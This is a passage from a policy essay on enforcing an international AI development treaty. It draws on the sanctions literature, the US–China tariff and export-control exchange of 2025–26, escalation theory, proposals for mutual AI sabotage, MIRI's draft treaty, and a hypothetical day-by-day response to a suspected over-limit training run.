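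Two features of the model make the penalty credible. A small tariff slightly benefits the countries that impose it, because it pushes foreign sellers to lower their prices. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, though ensuring this would require a change in trade law. A club of AI powers and chip producers would have neither advantage, because refusing to sell chips costs the seller money and China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. The model's result for a $100 carbon price applies more directly to AI, since it means that no moderate tariff is enough to enforce a sufficiently demanding promise.

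Membership is a bigger difficulty. Nordhaus's club can punish any single region because the others together are much larger. An AI club without China would look like today's export controls. If China and the United States both joined, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off whichever of the two cheated. They might do so to China, but it is hard to imagine them withholding chips from the United States, because South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands rely on it for defence under treaties and Taiwan relies on it for weapons.

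### How often sanctions work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the standard count of how often sanctions work, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues examined about 200 episodes since the First World War and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent. The success rate was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy and about 30 per cent when the aim was to weaken a rival's military. Making a state hand over late test results would be a modest change, while making it give up a secret frontier model would be closer to weakening its military.

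Robert Pape thought even this too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that in most of the rest, force had settled the matter or the target had never made the concession. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace war, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they had contributed to a result.

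Both counts draw mostly on cases in which a government went ahead with sanctions. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets that expect to give in have reason to do so when threatened. President Bush, for example, lifted steel tariffs days before European retaliation was due. The recorded cases are therefore those in which the target resisted the threat. A penalty in an AI treaty would also have to work mostly by deterring breaches, and such successes leave researchers almost no evidence to count.

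Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments are most willing to threaten their adversaries but least likely to get concessions from them, because an adversary expects more conflict and fears that giving in once will invite further demands. Allies are more likely to concede. By that reasoning, an American threat would work better on a Dutch toolmaker than on the Chinese government, and a Chinese threat would work better on a country that hosts data centres than on the United States.

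Restrictions on computing can work even if the violator's government never gives in. A violator that loses half its computing trains its next model more slowly for as long as it can't get chips elsewhere. Most of the sanctions in these studies, such as embargoes on sugar or oil, lack this advantage because they work only if the target's government decides to change course.

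## How retaliation escalates and what can contain it

A penalty can slow a violator even if its government never gives in, but that government can also retaliate. In 2025 the United States and China retaliated against each other's penalties for seven months, using tariffs, export controls and restrictions on minerals. They had no AI agreement to enforce, but enforcing one would probably rely on the same tools.

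### The exchange of 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced a 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 per cent he had already imposed over the fentanyl trade. China matched the 34 per cent two days later.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7–9 April | Announces another 50 per cent, then raises the April tariff to 125 per cent | Raises its own to 84 per cent |
| 10–11 April | Confirms a total of 145 per cent | Raises its own to 125 per cent |
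| 12 May (Geneva) | Cuts its total to 30 per cent for 90 days | Cuts its own to 10 per cent |
| 28–31 May | Stops some exports and accuses China of breaking the truce | Denies it and accuses the United States of new restrictions |
| 9–12 June (London) | Agrees on a framework to revive the truce | Starts licensing some magnet exports again |
| 29 September | Extends export controls to affiliates of listed companies | |
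| 9 October | | Announces much wider controls on rare earths |
| 10 October | Threatens an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software | |
| 14 October | Charges port fees on Chinese ships | Charges port fees on American ships |
| 30 October (Busan) | Suspends the affiliates rule for a year and cuts one tariff by 10 points | Suspends the October controls and promises to buy soybeans |

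These tariffs came on top of older ones. At the peak in April, the average rates were 164 per cent on Chinese goods and 146 per cent on American goods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026).

The April round stopped when further increases would have had little effect, since few goods still sell when a tariff more than doubles their cost. On 11 April China called the American strategy "a joke" and indicated it would ignore any further increases, according to Devdiscourse's *Trump's trade war with China in 2025*. A month later both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. The Washington Times (2025) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Geneva talks that neither side wanted "a decoupling".

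The Geneva truce was in trouble within three weeks. Trump said China had not eased its controls on critical minerals as promised. According to *Timeline of US Trade War with China*, a phone call between the two presidents on 5 June and the talks in London revived the truce.

In the autumn, each government had a new measure to trade away. The American rule applied export controls to any company at least half owned by firms on a restricted list. The Chinese controls covered goods made abroad with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare-earth content, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth restrictions reignite US-China trade war* (2025). Trump's threatened tariff was due by 1 November, which left three weeks for talks, and he and Xi Jinping were already expected at a summit in South Korea before then. At Busan they suspended the American rule and the Chinese controls, according to the White House's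 *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

The June talks are the best evidence here that retaliation can restore an agreement, because both governments went back to a bargain they had already made. The Busan deal is weaker evidence because each government mainly gave up restrictions it had introduced a few weeks earlier. Such a trade rewards governments for introducing new restrictions before a summit. Under an AI treaty, a government could start a forbidden training run to win concessions for stopping it.

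Tariffs also stayed above their old level. The average American rate on Chinese goods was 19 per cent in 2019 and 36.5 per cent in July 2026, while the Chinese rate on American goods rose from 21 to 31 per cent. The April tariff was a response to the trade deficit, not a broken promise, so China had no earlier commitment to return to. The exchange shows that each side could hurt the other and that both preferred to stop once they had been hurt.

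### A truce with an expiry date

The truce lasted through 2026 but did not lead to a settlement. In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and in July the administration partly replaced them with a 12.5 per cent tariff over forced labour. In August China responded to American restrictions on Chinese companies by tightening export controls on drones and putting six American entities on a countermeasure list. Its commerce ministry called these steps "overall restrained", according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

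In September the two governments agreed to extend the truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

Then, on 16 November, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected rented foreign data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. The next day, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

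China had paused a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November, and could have retaliated simply by letting the pause lapse. Instead, it extended the pause three days before it was due to end. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch".

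The truce was still in force in early December. An American investigation into Chinese overcapacity, due to finish by the end of the year, could bring new tariffs just before the truce expires.

### Why measured responses grow

Two sides that try to match each other exactly can still escalate. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) showed this with six pairs of volunteers who took turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine started each trial with a light force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The researchers told each person to press back exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent per turn. At that rate, it grows about thirteenfold in eight turns.

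The volunteers pressed too hard without meaning to when they reproduced a force with their own finger, but they were fairly accurate when they used a joystick that controlled a motor. The brain reduces the sensation of a force that the body produces itself. *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive* (Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert, 2006) found that a touch felt weaker even when the expected contact between two fingers never happened, which shows that the brain makes this reduction in advance.

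Governments have no such reflex, so the experiment is only an analogy for them. But officials do know the purpose and limits of their own measures better than they know those of a rival. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce said the effect of its rare-earth controls would be "very limited" and called its port fees "passive defense" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures*, 2025). American manufacturers saw the controls very differently, because China makes about 90 per cent of the world's permanent magnets.

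Each side could offset the error by deliberately holding back. If both aimed for 70 per cent of what seemed equal, and still overshot by 38 per cent, each response would be about 97 per cent of the last, and the exchange would slowly die down.

Each government also tends to date a dispute from the other's move. American officials dated the autumn dispute from China's rare-earth controls of 9 October. The Chinese ministry dated it from September, citing the restrictions the US imposed in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid, including the affiliates rule. Fortune (2025) reported that each side accused the other of violating the spirit of the truce. This defeats the contrite strategy described earlier, in which a government that breached by mistake accepts its punishment, because neither government thinks it deserves punishment if both believe they are responding to the other.

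Voters and rivals at home can punish leaders for backing down. The political scientist James Fearon called this punishment "audience costs" in 1994. In a survey experiment Michael Tomz published in 2007, roughly half of Americans disapproved of a president who threatened force and then did nothing, compared with about a third for a president who stayed out from the start. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard later argued that, in practice, leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Trump retreated from a 145 per cent tariff in about a month, and the White House could describe the Busan deal as a "massive victory". Domestic politics can also favour restraint, as when Xi wanted calm relations ahead of a leadership congress in 2027.

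In trade, a government can usually wait, because it can lift a tariff next month. A secret AI project leaves less time. In the earlier example of monthly reviews, a second alarm raised the probability of a breach from about 49 to 94 per cent. Waiting a month for that alarm takes a twelfth of a 12-month response window but half of a two-month one, so with the shorter window officials may decide to act on the first alarm.

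The other side can foresee this. In 1960, Thomas Schelling described how two sides that both prefer peace might still attack because each expects the other to strike first. In Gan's model of a pause, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months within two years, so the pressure to strike first would grow even if both governments kept their promises.

### The step to force

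A government that thinks it has no time for trade penalties may consider attacking a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang build a strategy on this possibility. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the buildings.

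Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

Sabotage of this kind does not enforce a promise, because a state could be attacked without having broken any rule. The attacker would be acting on a forecast of what the state's project was about to achieve. If Chinese officials overestimated an American model's capabilities, they could start a war over its release.

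In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that states could see a rival's progress well enough to know when to strike, or that an attack would delay the rival for long. Developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and bombing does not destroy their engineers' knowledge. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that a state that cannot see a rival's progress clearly may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

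In reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." If that is right, states have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone adopts it as a strategy, and governments should prepare for it. Poor visibility does not remove the threat either, since a state planning a secret project cannot be sure of staying hidden. But this is a better argument for deterrence than for stability, because a threat frightening enough to deter most projects can still lead to war over one that officials misread.

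In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn that trust. They ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This is difficult because the consequences that deter a country from breaking a promise today may not deter it once it has gained overwhelming power, and because its next government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

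Complete trust may be unnecessary, however. A rival would attack only if it thought that decisive superiority was possible, that the United States was about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to destroy its rivals' independence. If Chinese officials gave the first condition a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if the earlier ones held, they would put the overall danger at 12.5 per cent. If American restraint halved the chance they gave the third, their estimate would fall to about 6 per cent, which might be too low to justify risking nuclear war.

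### What the MIRI draft would do to a violator

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that combines inspection, sanctions and force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one ten-thousandth of the illustrative 10²⁸ used here. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

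The mildest measure requires the operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing, and to keep them off until inspectors can. The draft also allows for devices that would let the council disable chips remotely. Like the automatic suspension after an unexplained power reading discussed earlier, a shutdown does not require officials to accuse the other side of cheating. It also affects only the suspect site, whereas a response in kind would let the victim start a forbidden run of its own.

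If a party suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection of its own territory.

The draft lists sanctions and visa bans against states that persist, followed by disruption of ASI development "if needed". An article on protective actions would permit cyber sabotage and military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. Under the article, these actions must be necessary and proportionate, and other parties are asked not to retaliate for them.

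This goes well beyond a lawful countermeasure, which cannot involve force and can target only a state that has broken an obligation. The draft would also allow action against countries that never joined and so made no commitments. Its legal basis would have to be self-defence, but a training run would be hard to classify as an armed attack. Parties could perhaps consent in advance to having their own chips disabled, but they cannot consent on behalf of an outsider.

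Scher and colleagues accept that drawback because they expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. On that assumption, almost any response is proportionate. A government that put the risk of extinction at one in a million would see the same strike as aggression and would probably retaliate, whatever the treaty required.

### What can slow an exchange down

Governments seem less likely to retaliate against a penalty that they have already accepted as legitimate. In the Airbus and Boeing disputes, the EU waited 13 months for its own authorisation before it responded to the American tariffs. In April 2025, when no penalties had been agreed, China raised its new tariff on American goods from 34 to 125 per cent in a week. The EU was dealing with an ally, though, which must partly explain its patience.

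**Caps.** A cap on tariffs alone would shift retaliation to other measures. China sells the United States more than four times as much as it buys, so it has fewer imports to tax, and it turned to export controls and restrictions on American firms. A cap would therefore need to cover the total harm from all forms of retaliation, which is much harder to measure. The present truce has a partial cap. People familiar with the American overcapacity investigation told Bloomberg that any new tariffs would not raise the overall rate above the level agreed with China.

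**Delays** before a penalty takes effect can give governments time to settle. Officials had three weeks to meet before Trump's 100 per cent tariff was due, while the April tariff increases followed each other within days. In the 1978 Pan Am dispute, the two sides agreed to arbitration the day before the American penalty was due to start. A delay is dangerous if the violator can use it to finish a training run, so the disputed work has to stop first.

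The Busan deal suspended most measures for a year without repealing them, so the penalties will return unless officials act before the deadline. An AI treaty could reverse this default by having a penalty lapse on a fixed date unless inspectors reported a continuing breach. No leader would then have to announce a retreat. But a violator might wait for the date, so the penalty should end only after inspectors have confirmed that the breach has been undone.

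**Small first moves.** The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side begin with a small concession. It should announce the concession beforehand, invite the other side to reciprocate, and carry out the concession on schedule whether or not the other side agrees. It should make several such concessions even if the first gets no response, and keep enough strength to respond if the other side takes advantage.

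In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, the two governments agreed on a hotline ten days later, and in August they signed a partial test ban. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw this as a trial of Osgood's idea, though the Cuban missile crisis had already given both leaders a strong reason to seek an agreement. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. But when Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months.

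An AI power could start by publishing the chip count of one large data centre or inviting foreign inspectors to visit it. Pausing a frontier training run would be a much riskier first step, because the other side could gain an advantage by not reciprocating.

A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. American officials said that they proposed a call as soon as they learned of the rare-earth controls in October 2025 and that China put it off, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*. The two sides held working-level talks on 13 October, three days after Trump's tariff threat. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The Washington summit in September 2026 produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications,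 as well as the AI incident channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side has published a deadline for replying.

### A disputed training run, day by day

Suppose the operator of a Chinese data centre with a million chips has declared a training run of exactly 10²⁸ operations, the most the treaty allows. On the day the run should end, the site's power use does not fall. Chinese officials say the chips are now serving customers. American officials suspect training has continued.

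At the chip speed assumed earlier, the site could add about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a day. If it stopped after three days, the excess would be about 10²⁶. If the two governments argued for a month first, it would be ten times as large. A treaty could set these deadlines:

| Day | What happens | If China misses the deadline or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The United States reports the alarm through the incident channel | |
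| **1** | China confirms that it has received the report | The United States can demand an inspection at once |
| **3** | China explains the reading and restricts the connections between groups of chips, so that the site can serve users but not train efficiently | No new chip licences until it does |
| **5** | Inspectors enter | No rented computing until they enter |
| **20** | Inspectors report what the chips were doing | The restriction stays if China has withheld records |
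| **30** | Talks in a joint commission end, and the United States can announce a finding and a penalty | The United States relies on the inspectors' report |
| **40** | China deletes everything trained above the cap, and loses the use of 50,000 rented chips for 58 days | The suspension lasts 174 days, and American developers may exceed the cap by 10²⁶ operations |
| **98** | Access to the rented chips returns automatically | Access returns on day 214 if inspectors have confirmed the deletion |
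| **120** | A panel rules on whether the American response was justified | The panel rules without China |

The numbers are illustrative. The 58-day suspension takes away as much computing as the excess used, so officials do not have to judge how serious the breach was. The restriction on day 3 is based on a single alarm, and in the earlier example only about half of such alarms indicate a breach. Acting on that evidence is acceptable because the site can keep serving customers.

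If the inspectors find that it was doing only that, they lift the restriction on day 20 and the United States pays for the disruption. With 20 such sites, each reviewed monthly with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, this would happen about once a month. Officials would get used to the early steps, so an alarm would be less likely to cause a political crisis. They might also grow careless and treat a real breach as another false alarm.

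The fifth day is the most dangerous because if China refuses to admit the inspectors, the United States loses its best source of evidence just as its suspicion grows. The scheduled response is to cut off rented computing, and China might stop mineral exports in return if it believed the alarm was a pretext for spying. The restriction on the chips would still give both governments some time, as long as American monitors could confirm it from outside, for example through sensors already installed at the site.

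A hidden site would have no such sensors. China could deny that the site existed, and the United States might have to reveal an informant or a satellite's abilities to say where to look. By then the run might be months old, and nobody could have restricted its chips on day 3.
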